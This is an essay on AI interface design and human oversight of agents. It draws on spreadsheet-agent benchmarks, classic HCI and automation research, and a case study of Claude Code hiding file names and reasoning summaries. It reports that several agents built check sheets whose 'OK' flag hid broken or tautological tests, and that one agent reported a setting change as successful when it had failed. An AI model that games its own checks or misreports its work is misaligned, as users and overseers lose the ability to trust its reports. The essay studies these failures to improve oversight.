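# Interface design for human-AI collaboration: does usability serve the machine's efficiency or the user's understanding?

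## What makes an AI interface usable, and what makes it understandable?

Human-computer interaction studies how people use computers and how designers can make them easier and safer to use. The field centres on the interface, which for an AI system is everything through which a person instructs the system, sees its work and intervenes in it, including the defaults that apply when the user changes nothing. For most of the field's history, the user carried out the task and the software supplied the tools. Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, changed this by letting a user describe a result in a sentence and receive it finished. Many products now run agents, AI systems that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal using software tools. Users therefore do less of the work themselves but have more of it to judge, and an interface designed to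 make tasks easier to carry out may give them very little help with that.

Suppose an analyst asks an agent to value a company as of 20 July 2027. The agent returns a workbook with a cover page, labelled inputs, a sheet of checks and a final figure. It converted future cash into present value with Excel's NPV function, which in this workbook values the cash as of 31 December 2026, but did not carry the result forward the 201 days to 20 July. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the valuation is about 5% too low. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, use this mistake to illustrate how an agent can skip a step and still produce a "reasonable-looking number". The analyst can read the figure and paste it into a presentation within seconds, but to find the mistake she has to open the formula, know how NPV sets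 the valuation date and compare that date with the one she requested.

AI agents often produce workbooks that look finished but contain wrong answers. Poeltl and colleagues gave 101 spreadsheet-building tasks to 20 agents, each a model combined with a product or other software. The best agent passed 16% of the tasks when grading also covered layout, reusability and ease of audit. On the numbers alone, the best agent got every answer right in 59% of the tasks of medium difficulty or above, and in 45% of the hardest. As the tasks grew harder, the workbooks stayed complete and tidy, but more of their answers were wrong.

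Some of that tidiness only looks like checking. Nearly every agent added a sheet of pass/fail tests with a single summary flag, and in dozens of workbooks the flag could show "OK" while some of the tests were broken. In one, the flag's formula counted cells containing "FAIL" but skipped cells containing an error value. Another agent set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then tested whether the forecast lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which an average always does.

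### Usability as a standard defines it

In *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) gives the usual definition of usability: the extent to which particular users, in a particular setting, can achieve particular goals with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users achieve their goals. Efficiency is the time, effort, money and other resources they use in relation to the results. Satisfaction is how far their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to using the system meet their needs and expectations.

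By this definition, the workbook with the wrong date is not very usable because it is inaccurate. Under the standard, usability is an outcome of use and covers more than "ease-of-use", so the same screen can be usable for a valuation specialist who knows how NPV handles dates and much less usable for a trainee who does not. The time spent checking the workbook also affects its usability. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that an experienced modeller would need about nine hours to build it, so if an audit takes six hours, the agent has saved at most three.

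Completeness, speed and satisfaction are apparent as soon as the workbook arrives, but accuracy becomes apparent only after somebody checks, and perhaps never. A product team that times its users up to delivery and then asks how they liked the result will record high usability for a wrong valuation. So the conflict between usability and catching errors comes mostly from how people experience and measure usability, not from the concept itself.

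### The gulf of execution and the gulf of evaluation

*Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) gave the field its terms for two gaps between a user and a machine. The gulf of execution lies between a person's goals and the commands the machine accepts. Designers bridge it by making the commands match the way the user thinks about the task. The gulf of evaluation lies between the machine's state and the person's understanding of that state in terms of their goals. Designers bridge it with displays that offer a good conceptual model of the system and are easy to perceive and interpret.

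Norman's longer model divides the cycle into seven stages. The user establishes a goal, forms an intention, specifies a sequence of actions and executes it, then perceives the new state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the goal. An LLM takes over most of the specifying and executing. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2023) argues that LLMs therefore narrow the gulf of execution, but that the gulf of evaluation may grow because the output comes from a probabilistic process and is harder to interpret and judge. The paper adds a "gulf of envisioning", where the user may not know what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what to expect back. This gap also makes checking harder, because a user who never settled what a good valuation would contain has little to compare the delivered one with.

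A distinction from 1985 gives another reason to expect the gulf of evaluation to widen. Hutchins and colleagues contrasted interfaces built as conversations, where the user describes actions and the system describes results, with interfaces built as small worlds, where the user acts on the objects and watches them change. They wrote that spreadsheets had many features of the second design, and they called a conversational interface an "intermediary to a hidden world". Putting an agent in a panel beside the grid turns the spreadsheet back into a conversation. An analyst who builds the valuation by hand makes every choice herself and sees each formula's result as she enters it, whereas one who delegates the work sees all the choices at once, after the agent has made them.

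Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, watched eight people use a spreadsheet agent that paused after each step, described the step in plain language and highlighted the cells it had changed. Four of them still complained that the computed values hid the logic. They could click on individual cells to read the formulas, but this was impractical across a large range. All eight said they needed a "second pair of eyes" to suggest what to look at.

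People were bad at checking spreadsheets long before AI. Thorne and Collins (2026), in *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures between 1995 and 2026, and 71 came from ordinary mistakes in formulas, data entry or data handling. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign and turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund disclosed a loss of about $92 million from one mistyped date. These public cases cannot give an error rate, but the field audits that Thorne and Collins cite found errors in roughly one to five percent of calculating cells. *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements* (2026) describes a "problem of confidence" whether the spreadsheet comes from a colleague, a student or an LLM. A reader can easily confirm that each input has its own cell,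 that calculations use formulas and that labels are present, but has no comparably easy way to establish that the model is accurate. AI exposes many more people to this problem because they receive spreadsheets they did not build.

### Understanding the output, the process and the limits

"Understanding an AI system" can refer to three different things, and an interface may support one of them while neglecting the others.

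A user may understand the output, which means knowing what a figure stands for, its unit and the date it applies to. In the valuation task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when the question asked for a cash-flow movement of 26.4 million. A reader who knows the difference between a balance and a movement, and can see which one the cell contains, will catch the error without studying how the agent worked.

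A user may understand the process, meaning the data, assumptions and steps that led to the output. The NPV mistake is visible only in the process, because valuations for December and July are both plausible.

Or a user may understand the system's limits, meaning what it does well and where it tends to fail. This understanding is part of the user's mental model, a working idea of what a system does, what it can do and where it goes wrong. Norman held that such models give people "predictive and explanatory powers". With older software, designers could supply most of the model through a metaphor such as the desktop or the clipboard. Subramonyam and colleagues argue that users lack adequate models of LLMs. *AI as Teammate or Tool* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 24 studies, reports that many users struggle to form accurate models of how AI systems err.

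The spreadsheet results suggest that a good mental model of an agent would include the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. Among the 12 Claude and GPT agents that Poeltl and colleagues tested, 85% of the workbooks with wrong answers went wrong because the agent misread the instructions or lacked professional judgment, and 13% because it made an error in building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the eight other agents, the shares were 52% and 47%. Somebody using one of the stronger Claude or GPT agents should therefore spend more effort checking whether it answered the right question than checking its arithmetic. That approach would work badly with a weaker agent, even though the interface may look much the same.

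To check an AI's answer, users must understand what it means, since they cannot compare a figure with anything until they know what it represents. Whether they must also understand how the AI produced it depends on the task. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu use a maze as their example in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a research synthesis from Microsoft. If the AI answers only that a path exists, the user must solve the maze to check. If it draws the path, the user can trace it without knowing how the AI found it. To check a valuation, however, the user needs the assumptions and formulas that determined the figure. Knowing the system's limits helps users decide which answers to check and what to look for, but it cannot confirm or refute any single answer.

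Users also need to see the result itself, not just an account of the process. *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of agents on business software, includes a case in which a user asked an agent to turn off an automatic email reply. The agent supplied text where the setting needed an on/off value, and because any non-empty text counts as "on", the reply stayed active. The call produced no error, and the agent reported success, quoting the returned value and a timestamp as evidence. A user could follow every step of that report and still believe the reply was off. Only checking the setting itself would reveal the failure.

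Sabouri and colleagues tested how much understanding an agent's process helps people catch its errors. They built an agent called PISTA that pauses at each consequential step, shows the formula and the data it reads, and lets the user correct that step alone. Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent that made all its changes at once and then summarised them. When asked to explain what the agent had done and why, participants made an average of 4.38 substantive points after using PISTA and 2.94 after using the ordinary agent. They noticed slightly more problems per session with PISTA, 2.12 against 1.75, a small difference for a sample this size. The share of task requirements they met was nearly the same, at 0.53 with PISTA and 0.50 without. One participant said they felt less need to be thorough because they trusted PISTA more. Better understanding is worth having, but in this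 study it did little to improve correctness.

### Reliance and how to measure it

What users do with an AI system's output ultimately matters more than what they understand. Reliance means acting on that output or leaving a decision to the system. In *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance, which is a behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person who distrusts an AI system may still rely on it under a tight deadline.

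Overreliance means accepting a wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it oneself, is one of several causes of overreliance. The analyst with the wrong valuation date might have skipped the check because of automation bias. Or she might have checked carefully but not known the convention, in which case urging her to be more vigilant would not help.

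The two kinds of failure need separate measures, each with its own denominator:

- overreliance = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- underreliance = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

A hypothetical AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and its user accepts 88 of the right answers and 7 of the 10 wrong ones.

| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 88 | 2 | 90 |
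| AI is wrong | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The user accepts 95 of the AI system's 100 outputs. They reject 2 of the 90 correct outputs, so underreliance is only 2.2%, but they accept 7 of the 10 incorrect ones, so overreliance is 70%. The user therefore misses most of the errors that checking was supposed to stop. If the user replaces all five rejected outputs with correct answers, 93 of the 100 final answers are right, three more than the AI system would have achieved alone. If all five replacements are wrong, the total falls to 88.

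The acceptance rate conceals this because it mixes the two groups. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *U* for underreliance and *O* for overreliance:

acceptance = *p* × (1 − *U*) + (1 − *p*) × *O*

If 90 of 100 answers are right (*p* = 0.9), an acceptance rate of 95% is compatible with any overreliance from 50% (the user accepts all 90 right answers and 5 of the 10 wrong ones) to 100% (the user accepts 85 right answers and all 10 wrong ones). Acceptance rate becomes a weaker measure of error detection as the AI system improves. When 99% of outputs are right, a user who accepts every right output and catches every error has an acceptance rate only one percentage point lower than a user who accepts everything.

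Better systems also make overreliance harder to estimate, because they make fewer errors. If users accept seven out of ten wrong outputs, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A company can count clicks on an "accept" button automatically, but measuring overreliance requires knowing which outputs were wrong, and that takes experiments with planted errors or expensive audits.

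Acceptance is an imperfect sign of reliance, since the user may have reached the same answer independently. Some researchers therefore ask for the user's own answer before showing the AI's, and count how often people switch. For numerical estimates, they use the "weight of advice", which is the change in the user's estimate divided by the gap between the user's first estimate and the AI's. An analyst who first estimates $60 million, sees $80 million from the AI and settles on $75 million has a weight of advice of 0.75.

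Fok and Weld, as reported by Passi and colleagues, raise a reasonable objection to grading reliance case by case. If a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure and follows an AI system that is right 99.999% of the time, they have made the sensible choice, even in the rare case where the AI turns out to be wrong. On this view, people rely appropriately when they follow whichever party they should expect to do better. That standard is fair for judging the person but less useful for judging an interface, because the expected accuracy of the user's own judgment depends partly on how hard the interface makes it to check the AI's answers.

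Accept-or-reject measures treat each output as wholly right or wholly wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that an LLM's output is often partly correct, and that users may keep some parts and discard others. They propose asking whether the user achieved the intended outcome. The valuation workbook has to answer 130 questions. If 129 of the answers are right and the analyst accepts the whole file, counting by workbook gives one case of overreliance out of one, while counting by answer gives 129 correct acceptances and one mistake. How much that mistake matters depends on whether it is the figure that sets the price.

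## Should people operate the machine or delegate to it?

The analyst in the valuation example could have built the workbook herself but chose to delegate the job to an agent. Researchers were arguing over that choice decades before an agent could value a company. They raised most of the current worries about AI agents when discussing photocopiers, industrial plants, aircraft and web browsers.

### A photocopier that tried to follow its users

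In the early 1980s Xerox sold copiers with many functions. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains that the extra functions had little commercial value if customers could use only three or four of the copier's functions, because competitors' machines had the same ones. Longer instructions risked overwhelming people, so Xerox turned to an "expert help system", software that would guide the user through a job as a knowledgeable colleague might.

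Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, filmed people using this system for the first time. She gave them jobs that she knew caused trouble in real offices and then left them alone. Some worked in pairs, so they explained to each other on camera what they thought was going on. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), which became a book in 1987, describes the study.

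The user began by describing the job on a screen, for example two-sided copies of a bound document. The software matched the description to a stored plan and displayed the plan's instructions a few at a time. Sensors registered a handful of events, such as a cover closing or a document entering the feeder. After each event, the software checked the plan backwards from its last step until it found a requirement the machine did not yet meet, then displayed the instructions for meeting it.

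Often this worked well. One pair decided to redo a copy at a smaller size while the document was still on the glass and the cover was closed. The software skipped to the start button, as a helpful person would have. It had no record of their first attempt, but the closed cover happened to be enough for it to select the right step.

To see why the machine failed at other times, Suchman divided each episode into four columns: what the users did that the machine could not detect, what they did that it could detect, how it responded, and the designer's reasoning. In the episode below, two people want four copies of a multi-page document. Older copiers took one page at a time, but this one needed the whole stack in the feeder.

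| What the users did or said | What the machine detected | What the machine did | What the design assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded page one, meaning to do the rest later | A document in the feeder | Offered the start button | The feeder held every page |
| Started the machine to copy page one | The start command | Printed four copies and reported them made | The job was complete |
| Asked, "So it made four of the first?" | Nothing | Nothing | – |
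| Swapped page one for page two | The feeder empty, then full again | Told them to remove the originals | The old originals were still there |

After that, the users and the machine were each waiting for the other. Suchman called this kind of trouble a garden path. The users made their mistake at the first step, but every later display fit their wrong idea of the procedure, so nothing prompted them to question it. In conversation, people assume they have been understood when the other person moves on. The users read each new display the same way, as confirmation that their last action was right.

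A pair who wanted five copies of a bound document had the opposite problem, which she called a false alarm. The copier first needed a loose master copy, so it produced a single sheet. "We're supposed to have 5 copies and we only got one," one of them said. They had done everything correctly, but they searched for an error while the display went on to the next step.

A bystander who knew the copier and overheard the users would have cleared up either problem in seconds. Suchman described the machine as having only a "key-hole" view of its users, and the designers filled in the rest by assuming that people were carrying out the plan. She accepted that added tests, such as a sensor that counts pages, would catch some cases, but each test requires a designer to foresee the misunderstanding. Her recordings cannot show how common such failures were, since she deliberately picked newcomers and difficult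 jobs, but they show in detail how a machine can respond correctly to everything it detects and still leave its users confused.

### What automation leaves for people to do

Suchman's users still did the copying themselves, but in process plants and cockpits, automatic systems had taken over most of the work, and people stood by in case something went wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that this arrangement defeats itself. She wrote that designers who think of operators as unreliable try to remove them, but still leave them the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary set of tasks, mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails, and gets little help in doing them.

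Taking over from the machine requires skill, which people keep up through practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with a few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may now perform like a novice. Operators also usually have to take over because something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, which requires more skill than ordinary running did, even though they have had less practice.

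Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall best what they use often, and they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Operators also need to know the plant's current state. Those who ran a process by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, whereas someone responding to an alarm has to act on very little information.

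Monitoring the machine is no easier, since vigilance experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display. An alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some managers made operators keep a log, but found that people can copy down readings without taking them in.

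Bainbridge considered another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to check those decisions, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. The computer takes more factors into account and works faster, so nobody can follow it in real time. The operator can only judge whether the outcome looks acceptable, using the same judgment the company had already found inadequate.

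Her remedies would add expense or slow the work. Operators could run the plant by hand for a short period each shift, or train on simulators. Automatic systems should fail obviously, because a controller that quietly compensates for a fault can hide the fault until it is beyond control. Where a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a pace that the person can follow, even if a faster method exists. Here efficiency and understanding conflict, and she was willing to give up some efficiency.

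She also speculated that good displays might have a drawback. Memory research suggested that people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning, so a display that operators absorb without effort might teach them little about the plant and serve them badly in an emergency. Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies, and much of it concerns settings where an operator has seconds or minutes to act.

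### Norman's case for better feedback

Donald Norman accepted this account of the difficulties but blamed the harm on automation working without giving its operators feedback. *The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989), published in a journal the following year, bases this argument on aviation incidents.

In 1985 one engine of a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it reached its limit, and by then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before they recovered it. On another flight, a fuel leak made the aircraft heavier on one side, and the autopilot compensated for the imbalance. The second officer noticed an odd fuel reading and mentioned it. The captain sent him to look at the wing, then saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, and the crew found the leak.

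Norman asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to a human first officer instead. From the captain's seat, this is also a kind of automation. But a first officer who had to keep correcting the aircraft would probably have said so, and the remark would have alerted everyone, even if nobody yet understood the cause. Norman concluded that crews need continual, informal feedback like this. Designers understandably omit it because the automatic equipment works without it, so the job seems finished once the device does what the customer asked.

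He supported the claim with an accident that involved no automation. A commuter aircraft crashed on Cape Cod in 1979 after its captain became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack. The first officer did not realise because this captain hardly ever answered him normally. When United Airlines had captains feign incapacity in a simulator, a quarter of the simulated flights hit the ground.

This case strengthens Norman's argument that silence is dangerous with or without a computer, but it weakens his comparison with human colleagues, who do not reliably supply the feedback he wanted machines to imitate. In the fuel-leak case, the information was available in the cockpit, since the wheel had turned in plain view. When Norman took part in an informal simulator re-run of the incident, the second officer missed the wheel's position even though he had read the accident report. So feedback has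 to attract attention at the right moment. Norman admitted that nobody knew how to design such feedback in general, and that existing attempts irritated people about as much as they informed them.

Norman thought the automation of his day had an awkward middle level of intelligence. It could take over the work but couldn't handle every abnormality or discuss what it was doing. He thought designers should make it either less intelligent or more intelligent. Even excellent feedback would not fully solve Bainbridge's problem, because a crew that hears about a leak early still has to fly the aircraft with whatever skill it has kept.

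### Shneiderman and Maes

By 1997 the question also applied to ordinary computer users. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland and Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory debated it at two conferences that year, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) records their exchange.

Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people act on visible objects. He describes the design in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*. The objects and the available actions stay on the screen, and people point, drag or press labelled buttons instead of typing commands. Each operation is quick, small and reversible, and its effect is visible immediately.

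He argues that if people see the effect of each action immediately, they can tell whether it brought them closer to their goal. If they can reverse it, mistakes do little harm, so they can explore. Because the same action always has the same effect, they can predict what the system will do. He concludes that people who start every action and can predict its result are in control, so they can reasonably be held responsible for the outcome.

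He also thought that people see things no programmer would have told an agent to look for. His laboratory plotted 4,700 cases of young offenders by age and by the number of days until officials decided on a treatment plan. Some odd lines looked like a bug, but clicking on them revealed a group of young people from one county, all brought in for drug possession on the same day.

Shneiderman thought agents fail at several of these steps. He doubted that software could easily work out what people intend, or that a vague statement of a goal would usually be enough. A system that adapts by itself will sometimes surprise its users, who then have to stop, find out what changed and worry about what will change next. He complained that agent designers rarely gave people a way to monitor an agent's performance, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous software encouraged the press to treat the computer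 as responsible. He thought people who wanted automation could control it themselves, for instance by recording their actions as a macro and replaying them.

Maes based her case for delegation on how computing had changed. Twenty years earlier, a file stayed where its owner had put it, and nothing changed unless the owner changed it. The web had no such order and changed constantly without the user's involvement. Computers were also spreading to people who could not program a video recorder, and users had more to keep track of but no more attention to give. Managers and professors with too much to do delegate to assistants and students, and Maes thought computer users would have to delegate too. In a statement for one of the debates, printed in Maes, Shneiderman and Miller (1997), *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, she predicted that direct manipulation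 would "have to give way to some form of delegation".

Her agents learned a person's interests and acted on them without waiting for a command. One, Letizia, tracked what its user read on the web and searched ahead for linked pages on the same subjects. Another, Kasbah, bought and sold second-hand goods. A student could tell it to ask $12 for a CD, go no lower than $9, and hold out for most of two months before cutting the price.

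She used the example of a car to answer the charge that agents take away knowledge and control. Even if her car had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, she would not repair it herself. She did not mind learning nothing about engines, because she preferred to learn about other things and could always call a mechanic. She gave up control over the details but could still decide whether the job was done to her satisfaction.

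The car example works because most drivers can tell whether a repaired car runs. It applies less to work whose faults stay hidden, and Maes knew her argument had limits. When an audience member asked about medical and cockpit systems, she replied that she worked on problems where errors did little harm, because she thought it would be very hard to make agents that were always right. If an agent suggests a dull web page, nobody suffers. Shneiderman answered that operators who cannot predict an automatic system will switch it off in an emergency, even when it might have helped. Bainbridge had heard of a plant where operators switched off the automatic system on ordinary nights unless managers were there to stop them.

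Maes and Shneiderman agreed on more than the framing of their debate suggested. Maes described agents as an addition to direct manipulation, since people would still need a good interface for doing things themselves and for bypassing the agent. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that software could adapt freely below the surface, as a car engine does, provided that what the user saw stayed predictable. Both thought the best agents so far were invisible, with no cartoon face, and both saw only a limited role for speech. Shneiderman said he could have written Maes's closing slide on user understanding and control. In response to the debate, Horvitz reviewed principles for combining automated services with direct manipulation.

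Shneiderman and Maes still differed on how much the user had to see. Shneiderman thought people could take responsibility because they controlled and followed the process. Maes agreed that users should be responsible for their agents, but thought it was enough for them to know roughly what an agent did and what its limits were.

### How the predictions have fared

Maes was right about delegation. People now give agents whole multi-step jobs, not just searches for web pages. But they have dropped her condition that errors do little harm. A valuation that is 5% too low can cost somebody a lot of money. Kasbah's user set a minimum price and could see at a glance whether the agent had sold below it, but the analyst has no such quick check for a valuation date.

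Shneiderman underestimated natural-language interaction. He told the 1997 audience that it had not been a success and that direct manipulation was the technology that had survived, which was a fair reading of the products of the time. He also expected people to shy away from unpredictable systems, yet chatbots became enormously popular even though they can give different answers to the same request. His doubts about vague goals have held up better, since even the stronger spreadsheet agents went wrong mostly by misreading the request or judging it badly.

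Visible objects help less than he believes when errors don't stand out. A spreadsheet keeps its objects on the screen, yet the people Sabouri and colleagues watched still wanted help deciding where to look. Anyone could see the line that the unusual cases formed in the plot of young offenders, but a spreadsheet formula that discounts to the wrong date produces a number that looks like any other.

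Suchman's key-hole is much wider with a language model. The copier could not register "we only got one", but a user can type those words to a model and get a sensible reply. The model still has no access to what the user knows but doesn't think to mention. With an agent, the user has a key-hole view too, because most of the work happens out of sight. The analyst who receives a tidy workbook is in much the same position as the pair who read that their copies had been made. What she sees is consistent with the agent having done what she asked, but also with its having made a mistake many steps earlier.

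Bainbridge's argument partly applies to office work. An analyst can spend an afternoon on a workbook, while a plant operator may have only seconds to act, and Bainbridge noted that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't rushed. Some answers are also far easier to check than to produce, such as a path through a maze. "Impossible" is therefore too strong for much office work. But her points about attention and practice don't depend on time pressure, and they matter more as agents improve, because a person who meets fewer errors has less reason to look for them. Norman later wrote similarly of self-driving cars that automation is most dangerous when it is "mostly there", because its supervisors become complacent. Whether people who delegate to AI lose skill as plant operators did is a question for newer experiments.

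Norman hoped that more capable automation could keep people informed, and today's agents can describe their work fluently at every step. With PISTA, such descriptions improved users' understanding more than their results. Descriptions can also be wrong, as with the automatic email reply that stayed on. Norman's imagined first officer is useful because he notices that he keeps having to correct the aircraft, and says so. An agent that skips a step without detecting it cannot report the omission, however well it writes. Norman foresaw this problem and wrote that useful feedback would require a machine to monitor its own monitoring. He said engineers could arrange this for a particular fault, such as a fuel leak, but did not know how to do it for unfamiliar faults.

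## Why do AI products hide what the machine is doing?

Norman thought that designers left feedback out because automatic equipment worked without it. In early 2026 Anthropic removed some feedback from Claude Code, its agent that programmers run in a terminal (a plain text window) to read, change and test software. Users objected in public and the developers replied there, so the reasons on both sides are unusually easy to follow.

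### From file names to "Read 3 files"

Before Claude Code changes a program, it searches for the files that seem relevant and reads them. It used to print the name of each file, but version 2.1.20, released on 27 January 2026, printed a count instead, such as "Read 3 files". Anthropic did not mention this change in its release notes. The closest entry was about "collapsed" groups of reads and searches, which would now be described in the present tense during the work and in the past tense afterwards.

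Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team discussed the change with users on the forum Hacker News on 11 February. Several said they had used the file names to stop mistakes early. One would see Claude reading the wrong files, interrupt it and supply the missing context, which saved thousands of tokens, the fragments of text that models process and vendors charge for. A chief technology officer explained that in a large company's code, files containing the word "payment" may belong to different parts of the business. The first few file names showed whether Claude had picked the right part, and the officer could then turn to other work.

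That check took about three seconds and didn't require reading any code. It also checked the right thing, because an agent that has misread a request, as some of the spreadsheet agents did, often starts by opening the wrong files.

Another user in the thread worked with a screen reader, software that reads the text on a screen aloud line by line, so its users cannot skim. With the names gone, this user could either hear nothing useful or turn on "verbose mode" and hear the agent's reasoning, the transcripts of its helper agents and the full contents of files. The user wrote that sighted users had lost some convenience, but "I lost the ability to trust the tool."

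Cherny said the old display no longer suited the product. A year earlier, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before going wrong, but now it often ran for minutes, hours or even days. Longer runs produce more output, terminals have little room for it, and users had complained of being overwhelmed. The team wanted to show the most relevant details by default and let users reveal the rest with a keystroke. Staff had used the new display for over a month before its release, and he said most users preferred it, though he gave no figures. He admitted that the team had "missed the mark" for some users.

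Cherny changed verbose mode to show file names and search patterns, rather than putting the names back into the default display, and moved the fuller detail behind a keyboard shortcut. This gave the objectors what they had asked for but made things worse for people who relied on the old verbose mode, including one whose scripts recorded its output. Because the mode kept its name, others still rejected it in the belief that it produced a flood of text, and Cherny conceded that the team probably should have renamed it. He assured the screen-reader user that the new mode spoke only the file paths, but did not answer when they asked whether anyone on the team used a screen reader.

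On 17 February Anthropic (2026) added a line showing the current file or search pattern while the agent was working on it. That restored the three-second check for anyone watching at the time, but not for someone who came back later to see what the agent had read or searched for. Outsiders filled that gap with their own tools. *Claude Code hid file-access data* (Sawers, 2026) describes a new open-source tool for observing the agent. A third-party patch, *Show File in Collapsed Read*, puts the file names in brackets after the count. Its developers point out that the program already had the names and discarded them when the line collapsed.

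That company shipped the change as an improvement, but the code editor Cursor had treated the same loss of information as a bug a few weeks earlier. When a user complained in *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, a staff member called it a likely "UI regression" and passed it on for repair.

### Hiding the reasoning

File names record what an agent did. Current models also write out reasoning before they answer or act, and Claude Code used to show users a summary of this reasoning. Around 1 April 2026, Anthropic stopped producing these summaries by default in interactive sessions. It listed the change under "Other wins" in a weekly digest, along with the setting that restores them.

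In early April, Cherny wrote in a second Hacker News thread that the product hid the reasoning "since most people don't look at it", and that skipping the summaries reduced the time users wait for a response. He said the change affected only the display and the model still reasoned as before.

Cherny was answering a user who had analysed stored transcripts and concluded that the model's reasoning had become about 67% shallower by late February. He replied that the transcripts contained no reasoning when the display was off, so the user might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. He may have been right about that analysis, but if so, the change had also removed some of the evidence users needed to tell whether the product was getting worse.

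Claude Code was getting worse at the time, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. One of them, on 26 March, was meant to clear old reasoning from the model's working history once, after a session had been idle for an hour. Because of a bug, the software kept clearing it at every turn, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive. Users could see the symptoms but not the cause, which took Anthropic more than a week to find and confirm. Visible summaries might not have helped much, since the company's reviewers and automated tests also missed the bug.

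Some people did read the reasoning. One participant in the April thread sometimes used it to stop Claude when it headed the wrong way, but more often to work out afterwards what had gone wrong. Another realized from reading it that they had left an instruction out of their request. A third had written software that automatically interrupted the agent when its reasoning contained words such as "pragmatic", which in their experience were a sign of a poor fix. Tangermann reports in *Anthropic Customers Creeped Out by Its Newest Models* that developers at workshops in London raised the missing reasoning with a Bloomberg columnist in May. Cat Wu, Claude Code's head of product, told the columnist that the company had communicated too little, but did not say that the product lacked controls.

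Cherny may well be right about most people, but a count of views is the wrong measure of how useful the reasoning is. Someone who looks at it once a week, when a result seems odd, adds little to the count but may still catch a serious mistake. The count also leaves out anyone who would look if they knew what to look for.

### A default that most users kept

Anthropic's handling of another setting shows that people's acceptance of a default is weak evidence of what they want. "Reasoning effort" controls how much a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally gives better output but takes longer and uses more tokens. In February, Claude Code ran its newest model, Opus 4.6, at high effort. For some users, it reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen.

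On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort level to medium. In its own tests, this made the model slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. A dialog in the product explained the change, and after users complained that Claude seemed less intelligent, the company added start-up notices and an effort selector. Most people stayed on medium. On 7 April Anthropic reversed the decision, which it called the wrong trade-off, because users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple jobs.

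If the company had judged by what people did with the setting, it would have concluded that they were content with medium. One participant in the April thread did not know about the new default until the quality of the output collapsed, and estimated losing perhaps a day's work.

### Who gains from showing less

Users benefit directly from speed. The frozen screens were a nuisance, and nobody wants to wait for a summary they will not read. But Anthropic has not published how much time leaving out the summaries saves, and a quick response is little help if the agent is working on the wrong thing. A scientist in the February thread described waiting five minutes for Claude to finish, rejecting all its changes, and then waiting five hours for the usage allowance to renew.

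Users and the vendor can both benefit when the model reasons less. Customers who pay by the token save money, and those on a fixed monthly subscription reach their usage limits later, which Anthropic gave as one advantage of medium effort. Under a fixed price, each extra token uses the company's computing power without earning it anything. This gives Anthropic a financial motive, but there is no evidence that saving money mattered more than reducing delay in its decision. One user suspected that the company hid file names because wasted runs bring in revenue, but offered no evidence. There is better support for the claim that hiding the names can raise the user's bill. A developer complained of having to wait for the finished result, by which time the agent had spent $5 to $10 on the task.

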